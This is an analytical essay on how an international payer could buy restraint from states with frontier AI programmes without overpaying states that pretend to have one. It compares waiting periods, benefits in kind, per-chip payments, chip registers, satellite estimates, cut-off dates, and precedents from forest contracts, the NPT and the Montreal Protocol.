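Delay can separate the types without inspectors, but it can also make pretenders stop before serious states do. Suppose the payer offers a choice between 6 today and 12 after a wait so long that states value a gain at the end of it at only 30% of the same gain today. A pretender gains 6 − 2 = 4 by settling today and 0.3 × (12 − 2) = 3 by waiting, so it settles. A serious state would lose 4 by settling today, so it waits. The payer has spent 6 on restraint worth 1, and the dangerous programme will run for years before it stops.

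Alternatively, the payer could pay only states that had kept a real programme running throughout a waiting period. Suppose this costs a pretender 3 a year, while a serious state would have run its programme anyway. Ignoring interest, a pretender that waited three years for a payment of 10 would spend 9 to gain 8, so it would not start. With a two-year wait, it would still make a profit of 2. The drawback is that the payer must let serious programmes run for three more years, and one might succeed or cause an accident in that time.

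Waiting also sorts states by things other than seriousness. *Equitable screening* (2024) models a government that gives goods to people who differ in need and in wealth. Waiting is harder on the rich and paying is harder on the poor, so either method selects people partly by wealth. Among states, waiting may instead favour the rich, because a rich pretender could keep an idle laboratory open for three years more easily than a poor but serious state could keep a real one running.

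### Benefits that only a serious state can use

The payer can make the offer less attractive to pretenders instead of making it costly. Nichols and Zeckhauser show how benefits in kind do this. Suppose a welfare programme gives $5,000 to people with low incomes, who spend $2,000 of it on cheap housing. Some recipients are impostors who hide a larger income and live somewhere better. If the programme instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of cheap housing, the people it was meant for are no worse off, but the impostors lose because they value that housing at less than $2,000.

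The result q_P ≥ q_S assumes that a payment is worth the same to both types, as money is. The payer could instead offer a package in kind, such as jobs in medical or climate research for engineers who lose their posts, compensation for contracts that AI companies have to cancel, and foreign customers for those companies' other products. Suppose this package is worth 11 to a serious state but only 1.5 to a pretender, which has few such engineers or companies. The serious state gains 11 − 10 = 1 by accepting. The pretender would lose 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it declines.

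The package may cost the payer more than it is worth to the recipient. The table assumes that it costs 15.

| | 10 in cash | Package in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Serious states that accept | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pretenders that accept | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Value of the restraint to the payer | 126 | 120 |
| Cost to the payer | 100 | 60 |
| Payer's net gain | 26 | 60 |

The package remains the better choice until it costs the payer 23.5, more than twice what it is worth to a serious state. It also still works when more pretenders appear. The three newcomers that made the cash scheme collapse would decline this package too.

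The payer can add very little cash to the offer. Adding 1 would make it worth 2.5 to a pretender, which would then accept. More generally, a serious state needs benefits worth 10 in total, and less than 2 of that can be cash, so the benefits in kind must be worth at least 8 more to a serious state than to a pretender.

Few benefits are likely to meet that condition. Help with a power grid is worth about as much to a pretender as to a serious state. Access to the payer's AI models might be worth even more to a country that has none of its own. Advanced chips and training for researchers are worth more to a state with a real programme, but they would also help it restart that programme. The benefits that best separate serious states from pretenders may therefore be the most dangerous to give. Jobs and compensation are safer, but they might make up for only part of what a serious state loses.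 If they were worth 6 to a serious state, the payer would have to add 4 in cash, and every pretender would accept.

Resale is another weakness. Nichols and Zeckhauser assume that the government can stop recipients from selling what they receive. A pretender would accept the package if it could sell it for more than 2, which is only about 18% of what the package is worth to a serious state. A research job is harder to sell than chips. Chips are easy to resell, and the recent American action against a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them suggests that they are also hard to track.

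But a government can fake its need for jobs. It could register AI companies that do no work, describe ministry staff as redundant engineers and collect their salaries. Even a partly successful deception could be enough, because the package becomes attractive once its value to the pretender rises from 1.5 to just over 2. The payer could make faking harder by checking employment records from before the scheme, or by letting each research institute choose whom to hire, provided it is free to leave posts empty.

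Donors may also choose the wrong goods for reasons of their own. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that welfare programmes often provide better goods than recipients would buy, perhaps because their designers have higher incomes. Such goods are more attractive to impostors. Similarly, a payer whose companies wanted to export power stations might prefer a package that almost any government would accept.

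### What menus can do for forests

Forest conservation offers the most encouraging evidence for menus. Mason (2018), in *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents*, shows how wasteful a uniform payment can be. The United States lost an average of 1.3 million acres of forest a year between 1982 and 1997, out of about 400 million acres outside federal ownership. A subsidy for every acre left standing could therefore pay for all of that forest, even though owners would have cleared less than 1% of it a year without the subsidy.

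Mason and Plantinga (2011) propose a menu of two-part contracts in *Contracting for Impure Public Goods*. Plantinga explains in *How well can we predict land use?* that each contract pays the landowner for every acre of forest and then takes back a lump sum. A contract with a higher price per acre takes back more, so it suits owners who will have a lot of forest.

An invented case of two owners with 100 acres each shows how this saves money. Without payment, one would keep 20 acres as forest and the other 80. Adding k acres of forest costs either owner 2.5k² dollars. The government could pay both owners $60 for each acre of forest, or it could let them choose between $20 an acre minus a flat $440 and $100 an acre minus a flat $7,800.

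| | $60 an acre for everyone | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Acres added by the owner with 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Acres added by the owner with 80 | 12 | 20 |
| Government's payments | $7,440 | $2,240 |
| Owners' cost of adding forest | $720 | $1,040 |

The owner with 20 acres breaks even on the small contract and would lose money on the large one. The owner with 80 acres gains $1,200 from either, so adding a few dollars to the large contract would make it the better choice. The menu adds the same 24 acres for less than a third of the money, although it costs the owners slightly more because one of them does most of the work.

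Mason and Plantinga's simulation of the whole United States has the same pattern. They estimate that optimal contracts would cost the government about $4 billion a year less than a uniform subsidy for an increase of 50 million acres. In the published version, *The additionality problem with offsets* (Mason and Plantinga, 2013), the saving is $5.3 billion for 61 million acres, while landowners' costs rise by only $110 million. The Grantham Research Institute's abstract of a talk by Mason, *The Additionality Problem with Offsets*, gives savings of $1–6 billion for 11–22 million acres. The saving therefore depends heavily on the target and the version of the model. Plantinga's results for individual areas also vary.

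| | Forest added (acres) | Government cost with menu | Government cost with uniform subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 181,000 | $12.0 million | $59.5 million |
| Minnesota | 1,262,000 | $84.5 million | $163.0 million |
| Western Oregon and Washington | 7,000 | $0.4 million | $8.0 million |

These are simulations, so they show what well-designed contracts could save if landowners behaved as the model predicts. Even if they do, AI is a harder case. An extra acre of forest is worth the same to the government whoever grows it, so the government can get more of them from owners who can add them cheaply. With the menu, it saves money by requiring fewer acres from owners for whom forest is expensive, such as the owner who adds 4 acres instead of 12. An AI payer could reduce the pretenders' rent in the same way, by requiring less restraint from the states that would give up the most, but those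 are the serious states, whose restraint it wants to buy.

The government in the forest model also knows how costs are distributed across landowners, though not any particular owner's costs. Mason concedes that this assumption may not be harmless. The government can estimate the distribution from years of data on land use and soil, but no comparable record exists of states giving up AI programmes. Courts can also make a landowner repay the lump sum, but no court could reliably make a government do so.

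### A payer that learns, and a payer that gives in

With only a few states, the payer cannot rely on averages. If a payer designs a menu of offers for thousands of landowners and slightly misjudges their costs, some will choose the wrong offer but the scheme will still work. The package worth 11 to a serious state leaves much less room for error. If the payer has overestimated its value by a little more than 1, the serious state will refuse it, and there may be only one or two others. The payer also has to guess how many states are serious. If each of three applicants has a 40% chance of being serious, the chance that all three are pretenders is still 22%.

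A menu can also fail because of how the payer responds to what it learns. In the earlier example, a three-year waiting period costs a pretender 3 a year. Once a state has begun to wait, the payer will conclude that it is serious, since no pretender should have started. After the first year, both sides would gain by cancelling the remaining two, because the payer could stop a dangerous programme sooner. But a pretender that foresaw this would expect to spend only 3 to gain 8, so it would start waiting too.

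Laffont and Martimort call this the problem of renegotiation. An inefficient contract term makes one type reveal itself, and afterwards both sides want to remove the term. In a two-period model, they compare contracts that separate the types at once with contracts that treat everyone alike in the first period. Separating them at once is better if the second period matters little. If it matters a lot, the buyer does better to learn nothing at first, because a producer that reveals its low costs will lose bargaining power later and wants compensation in advance. An agreement on AI is supposed to last for decades, so the payer may learn little in the early years about which states are serious.

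Either side might also break the bargain. Once a state has accepted the package worth 11, the payer knows that it is serious and might try to cut the benefits to 10. The state knows that its restraint is worth 30 to the payer and might threaten to restart its programme unless it gets more. A serious state that expected the payer to cut the benefits might prefer not to reveal that it is serious.

Above all, the payer has to be able to refuse cash to states that turn down the package. Suppose it has misjudged the package, which is worth 11 to one of the four serious states but only 9 to the other three. Those three turn it down, and so do the six pretenders. The payer cannot tell these nine states apart, but it knows that a third of them are serious, which is just above the share at which a cash offer pays for itself. Offering each of them 10 in cash would cost 90 for restraint worth 96. The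 payer therefore gains by giving in, and all six pretenders get paid. If only two serious states had turned down the package, the same offer would have cost 80 for restraint worth 66, and the payer could have refused to pay.

Higher stakes make it harder for the payer to hold firm. If stopping a serious state were worth 100, the payer would give in even if only one serious state had refused, because it could pay seven states 70 in total for restraint worth 106. A payer that will eventually settle with everyone cannot separate serious states from pretenders. Fey and Ramsay found the same limit in procedures that guarantee peace, and *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) proves that the limit remains no matter how heavily voters would punish a leader for backing down.

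A coalition could make its refusals more believable by fixing the budget in advance and requiring every member's parliament to approve any new offer, but it would then be slow to correct a mistake. In the example with the misjudged package, three dangerous programmes would continue because the package was worth 1 too little to each of the states running them.

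## Can payment follow chips, compute and talent instead of plans?

A payer could base payments on things that outsiders can count, rather than on what a state claims or which package it chooses. A pretender can announce a programme of any size, but it owns few chips. If the payment depends on chips, a serious state might be paid enough to stop, while a pretender would get too little to make pretending worthwhile. The obvious weakness is that a pretender can buy more chips.

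### A price for each chip

Suppose each serious state in the running example holds 100 chips and each pretender holds 5. The payer offers 0.11 for each chip a state hands over when it ends its programme. A serious state would earn 11, more than its reservation price of 10, so it accepts. A pretender would earn 0.55, less than the 2 it would give up, so it declines. With four serious states and six pretenders, the payer spends 44 on restraint worth 120 and gains 76, compared with 26 when it offered everyone 10.

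Any price from 0.10 to just under 0.40 attracts the serious states and deters the pretenders, so the payer does not have to get it exactly right. Such a price exists whenever a serious state has more than five times as many chips as a pretender, because the serious state's reservation price is five times as high. Here it has twenty times as many chips.

But suppose anyone can buy a chip for 0.06. A pretender can then buy 95 more and hand over 100.

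| | Serious state | Pretender with 5 chips | Pretender that buys 95 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at 0.11 a chip | 11 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Cost of chips bought for the scheme | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Loss from stopping | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Net gain from the deal | 1 | −1.45 | 3.3 |

If all six pretenders do this, the payer spends 110 on restraint worth 126 and gains only 16, less than it did from the uniform offer. The pretenders have also bought 570 chips, more than the 400 that the serious states had between them. (This assumes that the payer accepts at most 100 chips from each state. Without a limit, any state could earn 0.05 on every extra chip it bought.)

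The payer can stop the overbuilding by paying no more than the market price. At 0.06 a chip, nobody profits from buying chips to hand over, but a serious state is offered only 6 and refuses. Other numbers would usually give the same result, because a state buys chips that it expects to be worth more to it than they cost, and so will rarely give up a whole programme for the price of the hardware. A bonus of 4 for any state that hands over 100 chips would make up the difference, but a pretender would still make 2.3 by buying chips to collect it.

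Scher and colleagues suggest something close to a price per chip. Governments could buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. Modest payments might be enough for owners who move their chips, because they could still use them for permitted work and would lose much less than a state that ends its programme.

Making chips harder to buy would also help. If a pretender had to pay 0.095 for each chip instead of 0.06, the extra 95 chips would cost it just over 9 and the scheme would make a small loss. Export controls could raise the price that much or prevent the purchase. The payer can therefore offer more than the market price without making pretence profitable, if it also controls chip sales.

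### What a chip count shows

Chips show how much computing a state could do. Chipmakers know who their buyers are, and customs offices record many of the shipments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Five American companies hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

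The count is much less precise where governments are secretive or buyers use smugglers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

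These gaps are a serious problem for a treaty that depends on finding hidden chips. They matter less to a payer worried about exaggeration, because a state that wants to be paid will gladly show inspectors everything it has. The payer should worry more about real chips that belong to someone else, do not work or are not used in an AI programme.

A chip register would deal with some of this. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each member would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with the location, type and serial numbers of its chips. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners from manufacture to destruction.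 Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the register, and inspectors would check it through random audits. If two states presented the same chips, or one state borrowed chips for an inspection, inspectors should be able to tell from the serial numbers.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and find that seven include a register of chip locations. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that they depend on tools, such as reliable meters on chips, that are not yet good enough for a treaty.

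A register designed to catch hidden chips may also need different rules if it is used to set payments. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so that a state can't hide working chips among the scrap. If the payer used the same count, a pretender could buy scrap cheaply and sell it at the full price. Scher and colleagues do suggest that governments pay less for broken chips, and a payer would need to do the same.

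Even the unit of measurement can change the payment. Researchers usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, according to how fast they calculate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit. The two methods give different values for any chip whose speed relative to an H100 differs between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a payer should choose its method before states decide what to buy.

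### Rented and idle chips

Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. A state's researchers could train a large model on rented machines abroad while the state owned almost no chips. A payment per chip would be too small to interest this state, and would not affect its programme even if it accepted. Other states could be overpaid for chips that foreign companies own and use, including many of the chips in Gulf data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also warns that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it.

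The payer would need records from the companies that rent out computing power, and those companies may not know who their customers really are. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how Chinese users use rented compute unless rules require providers to identify their customers. With such rules, a payer might not need to buy a state's restraint, because it could stop the rental.

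Idle chips don't prove that a state is pretending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips can take extra time to install, so an honest state may have thousands in storage. A pretender might also keep its chips in boxes until the payer arrives. The payer could require a year of continuous use before it counts a chip, but electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. If each chip in the example stood for 1,000 real H100s, running the pretender's 95,000 new ones for a year would take about 580 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed five cents a kilowatt-hour, that would add only $29 million to the roughly $3 billion the pretender spent on chips. The pretender could even earn money by renting them out during that year.

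Hardware could eventually provide better evidence of how chips have been used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could produce verifiable claims about the chip's past and future use. A payer could then distinguish a chip used for a year to train models from one used for pointless arithmetic, if the agreement defined the difference well.

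Rivals would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fault in a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. A payer would still need an ordinary register for chips already sold without the feature.

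### Power and buildings

Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data centre without the owner's permission. Satellite images show its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and Epoch AI uses these features to identify AI sites. By September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites have much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An applicant for payment could invite inspectors into a small site, but old satellite photographs would be weak evidence of how large it was a year earlier.

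Estimates are rough even for large sites. Epoch AI says its method could misjudge cooling capacity by a factor of two in either direction, although its estimates have usually come within a factor of 1.5 of other evidence. In the worst case, twofold errors would make a serious state's 100 chips look like 50 and a pretender's 5 look like 10. The serious state would then seem to have only five times as many chips, and no price would separate the two. With errors of a factor of 1.5, it would seem to have almost nine times as many, which is enough for a price to separate them.

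Power is also a poor measure of compute when chips differ. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's estimate for the completed Stargate UAE works out at 0.5 kilowatts. A payment per megawatt would give Huawei's site about four times as much as Stargate UAE for the same compute, and would reward states for buying inefficient chips.

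Observed construction is still much better evidence than an announcement, since some announced programmes never get built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues against relying on permits and company publications alone. Even committed builders can be too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that satellite analysts expected large American projects to finish more than three months late, though the companies denied any delay. Images can also support ambitious forecasts. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage of construction on just 40 campuses, most of which already had cooling and electrical equipment outside.

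A finished building may contain no AI chips, and in a data centre the building costs less than the chips. The payer should check a state's chip register against each site's power and cooling capacity. If a state declares 100,000 chips at a site that can cool only 20,000, most of them are idle, nonexistent or somewhere else.

### Training runs and models

A completed training run is better evidence of a programme than a room full of chips, because it shows that a state's engineers can make the chips work together. But normally only the developer sees the run. Scher and colleagues would require states to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and to include the code, the data and an estimate of the compute.

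Inspectors could check such a report later if they had recorded the data centre's traffic at the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they take a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The owner would later have to show that the work it declared matches these fingerprints, and inspectors would not need to trust the owner's processors. But the method would not cover runs from before inspectors installed the equipment, and those runs matter most when a scheme begins.

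Verifying a training run may reveal little about a state's skill. If the payer rewarded compute spent on training, a state could run a huge, badly designed job, and the fingerprints would be genuine evidence of it. Paying for finished runs also encourages the activity that the payer wants to stop.

The payer could test the resulting model instead. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on capability, but they use compute as a substitute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Once it exists, evaluators can measure them directly if the state gives them access.

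A good score does not show who trained the model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Someone exaggerating their programme could present one of these as their own, perhaps slightly altered, and the test would correctly measure its high performance.

A chip register would help to expose the copy. Suppose the invented government presents a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even at the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, its 300 chips would have needed just over a year, so if it bought them last spring, they cannot have done all the training. If it claimed that it rented other chips for the rest, the payer could ask for the invoices. Each measure is fairly easy to inflate alone, but a pretender would struggle to produce chips, electricity bills, training records and a model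 that are all consistent with one another.

### Researchers

Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier AI research, which makes interviews and employment records a practical way to check whether restricted research has stopped. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that only two of the eight proposals they compare would monitor where researchers work.

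Governments can see payrolls at home, and outsiders can read published papers and job histories. These sources help identify well-known researchers but are much less reliable for counting everyone else. A pretender could give ordinary programmers impressive titles. Paying 1,000 of them $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, far less than a large stock of chips. A payment per researcher would therefore be easier to exploit than a payment per chip.

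Paying for talent would also buy less restraint than paying for chips, because the payer can take chips away, while researchers keep their knowledge and may move to another country's programme. Staff records are more useful for checking other claims. A state that says it trained a frontier model should be able to present the people who did it and have them explain how.

### Setting a cut-off date

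A payer can offer more than the market price without encouraging new purchases if it pays only for chips a state held on an earlier date. In the running example, a pretender that had 5 chips on that date earns 0.55 however many it buys afterwards, while a serious state that had 100 still earns 11.

The payer has to count chips as of a date before states expected to be paid. The HFC-23 scheme set its date too late, which gave factory managers time to raise their baselines. Building a data centre takes less time than negotiating many treaties. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest frontier facility so far took about four months. If talks lasted a year and the payer counted chips on the day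 of signature, a state faking a programme could have built a convincing site during the talks.

An early date also has a drawback, because serious programmes grow quickly. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a serious state's stock has grown at that pace to 100 chips while a pretender has held 5 throughout. The earlier the date, the fewer chips the payer counts for the serious state, and the more it has to pay per chip to bring that state's total payment to 10.

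| Cut-off date | Serious state's chips on that date | Lowest price it accepts per counted chip | What a pretender would earn at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 7 months ago | 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 14 months ago | 25 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 21 months ago | 12.5 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The pretender breaks even if the date is set 14 months back and profits if it is set any earlier, so the payer in this example needs a date less than 14 months back to separate the two types. If states have expected payments for longer than that, no such date will exclude all the chips they bought for the scheme. Detailed proposals for an AI agreement have been public since at least 2025, so an attentive government could already have started buying, although none is known to have done so for this reason.

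The payer also needs evidence about the past, some of which can come from sales records and archived satellite images. Scher and colleagues also want governments to gather intelligence on each other's clusters before an agreement begins. A register would be better, which is a reason to create one well before anybody discusses payments.

Any cut-off date treats some honest states unfairly. A serious state that had 5 chips on the cut-off date and 95 on order would be offered 0.55, so it would refuse and carry on. A cut-off in 2026 would miss much of Saudi Arabia's planned capacity in the same way. The payer could also count chips that a state had fully paid for by the date, but this would not help a state that was still raising money or that export controls had kept from buying. A state that held back out of caution would get less than one that had raced ahead. Forest payments based on past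 clearing have the same fault.

The NPT shows how long such a grievance can last. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and critics have long complained that it unfairly allows some countries to have the weapons and not others. Belfield expects a Secure Chips Agreement to attract similar criticism. If an AI cut-off gave early builders most of the money and also stopped latecomers from building, the latecomers could resent it for both reasons.

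As with a menu of offers, the payer will be tempted to make exceptions, here to the cutoff date. It would gain 19 by paying 11 to a serious state that got its 100 chips after the date, but if pretenders expect such exceptions, they will buy chips after the date too.

### Better methods and skill

Two states with the same chips can have very different programmes. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the state of the art in mid-2025 with a small fraction of the compute that the largest training runs use. Suppose a very skilled state needs only 20 chips to run a programme that is as valuable to it, and as worrying to the payer, as one that other states need 100 chips to run. At 0.11 a chip, it would be offered 2.2 and refuse. The payer would have to offer it 0.50 a chip, and at that price a pretender with 5 chips would be offered 2.5 and accept. The rule would also overpay a state that had bought 100 chips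 for prestige and never learned to use them, since that state would collect the full 11.

Completed training runs and interviews with staff could reveal some of this difference in skill, but nobody has a reliable way to turn that evidence into a price. A payer might let experts adjust the payment for skill, but every state would then try to impress the experts, and the payment would again depend on judgement.

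Better methods also let the same chip do more over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Sometimes it falls much faster, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 by itself. After three years at the usual pace, a state allowed to keep 5 chips for ordinary work could do with them what takes 135 chips today, which is more than the 100 that a serious state handed over.

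To hold such a state's capability constant, the payer would have to cut the state's chip allowance by two-thirds every year, which would soon leave too few chips for ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research that produces better methods, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A payer that adopted their approach could base its initial offer on a state's chips, but it would also need to tie later payments to what the state's researchers were doing.

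## Should every state get the same benefits, or its own deal?

A payment per chip follows a public rule, but it still gives some states far more than others, so every state has a reason to overstate how many chips it has. A payer could instead offer the same benefit to every state that joins an agreement, so that exaggerating its programme would not earn a member any more. But a benefit large enough to persuade the most reluctant state would be larger than the other states need.

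### What equal terms save and cost

In the running example, four serious states and six pretenders apply. A uniform payment of 10 leaves the payer 26 better off. If the payer knew each state's type, it could negotiate separately, pay the serious states 10 each and the pretenders nothing, and end up 80 better off.

Without that knowledge, separate deals lose their advantage. All ten states say they are serious, the payer gives each of them 10, and it again gains 26, but after ten negotiations instead of one. It could also gain less, because a state has a reason to claim it needs more than 10 when the price is negotiable, but not when the offer is public and fixed.

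| | Payer's gain |
|---|---|
| Same payment of 10 to every state | 26 |
| Separate deals, and the payer knows each state's type | 80 |
| Separate deals, and the payer believes every state is serious | 26 |
| Separate deals, and the payer also believes each state needs 15 | −24 |

Checks do not have to be very good to make separate deals worthwhile. Suppose they misjudge serious states and pretenders at the same rate, e. The payer forgoes a gain of 20 for each serious state it turns away and loses 9 on each pretender it pays. Its average gain is 80 − 134e, which is more than 26 if the checks are right at least 60% of the time. This assumes that the checks are cheap and the price stays at 10.

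If only states with AI programmes can apply, a country without one has to pretend it has one to be paid, even when every applicant gets the same benefits. The payer can remove that incentive only by opening the offer to states that admit they have no programme.

Giving every state the same benefit in cash would cost the payer far more than it gained. Suppose ninety other countries have no programme and would never start one. Paying all hundred states 10 each would cost 1,000, for restraint worth 126. A universal benefit therefore has to cost the payer much less than it is worth to the recipients. Access to finished AI systems might qualify, because the developer has already paid to train them and each new user adds only running costs. If the benefit cost 0.5 per member and was worth at least 10 to a serious state, all hundred states would join, and the payer would gain 126 − 50 = 76. That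 is almost as much as it would gain from separate deals with full knowledge, and no state would have a reason to lie about its programme.

But serious states may not value the benefit that highly. A country that can train good models of its own might value access to someone else's at only 4, and refuse the deal. If the payer offered serious states an extra 6 in cash, pretenders would again have a reason to exaggerate. A pretender that also valued access at 4 would gain 2 by joining on the ordinary terms, but 8 by holding out for the extra payment.

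### The nuclear treaty and its side deals

The NPT combines standard terms with separate deals. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) explains why those offering benefits might want both. A single treaty avoids negotiating with each state separately, but it gives more than necessary to every state that would have settled for less.

A simplified version of his model has ten states, which need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each state's restraint is worth 10 to the payer, and each negotiation costs 2.5, whether it produces a treaty or a deal with one state.

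| Payer's best plan of each kind | States that join | Payer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One offer of 5 to everyone | 5 | 22.5 |
| Separate deals only | 7 | 24.5 |
| One offer of 3 to everyone, plus separate deals | 7 | 26.5 |

The payer could attract the fourth state by raising the general offer from 3 to 4, but this would cost 7 in total, 4 for the fourth state and 1 more for each of the first three. A separate deal with the fourth state costs 6.5. The payer leaves out the last three states, because their prices and the cost of negotiating add up to more than 10.

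Verdier assumes that everyone knows what each state needs. If the payer had to rely on the states' own claims, each of the first seven could say it needs 7. Seven separate deals at 7 each would leave the payer with a gain of only 3.5, far less than it would get from one offer of 5.

Verdier sorts real countries into the same three groups. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined the NPT quickly. They were at peace with their neighbours, and membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. He thinks they would probably have given up the option of nuclear weapons for much less. Other states needed something extra. South Korea got a promise that American troops would stay, along with the threats over its French contract. The United States gave Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine money and help with negotiations. A few states, such as India, never joined.

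He also tested the theory against the dates on which 157 countries ratified the treaty. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41% lower than others, and those with a superpower's formal promise of defence at a rate 71% higher. American aid made little difference. Members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, were unusually slow to ratify, and the result for defence promises appears only when Verdier treats them as a special case. Many of the promises were also older than the NPT, so the figures show that protected countries joined sooner, but not that they signed in return for American protection.

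A standard benefit attracts members only if states cannot get it without joining. Under the NPT, outsiders could at first buy nuclear technology under looser inspection than members had to accept, until the United States and the Soviet Union, which controlled the supply of fuel, demanded full inspection from everyone. From 1977 to 1991 the supplier countries disagreed about exports and stopped coordinating, and countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of other years, though the Cold War could also explain some of that difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency still gives its members technical help in medicine, farming and energy, and countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, can be members. Access to a payer's AI models would be a similarly weak reward if a state could download nearly equivalent models for free.

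### Willing members and coerced ones

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, put more weight on coercion. They argue that most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, even if they have no bomb themselves. A few states want weapons anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers can do this only because so few states need coercing, and the other states comply partly because they expect the superpowers to coerce those few. Coe and Vaynman find support for this account in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

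If they are right, a state that exaggerates its ambitions may be coerced instead of paid. If forcing a state to stop would cost the payer 12, no state could get more than 12 for stopping, however much it claimed to need. But the payer could not afford to coerce many states at once. Coercing all ten in the running example would cost 120, almost the whole value of their restraint.

Coercion also requires the great powers to work together. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to do so after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became troublesome allies. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States and on its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. In the same forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether the United States would keep bearing the burden alone,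 and whether China would help.

Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective. Petrovics (2026) warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that competition between the great powers is weakening the whole nonproliferation system. An AI agreement would likewise require the United States and China to act together rather than compete for other states' loyalty.

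### A fund with common rules

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays states different amounts under the same rules. Its Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If a factory switches to a less harmful refrigerant, for example, the fund can pay for the new equipment, minus any savings it brings. A country with more factories gets more money, but a government can't get more by claiming that it values the old refrigerant highly.

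Since the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the treaty has also covered HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. The fund will not pay to convert HFC equipment installed after the start of 2020, or 2024 in countries on a later timetable. This works like a cut-off date for chips, because nobody can profit by building a factory now in order to be paid to convert it.

By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million per country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all members had met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. The payments may not fully explain this progress, since the treaty's limits are binding and the industry was developing alternatives anyway.

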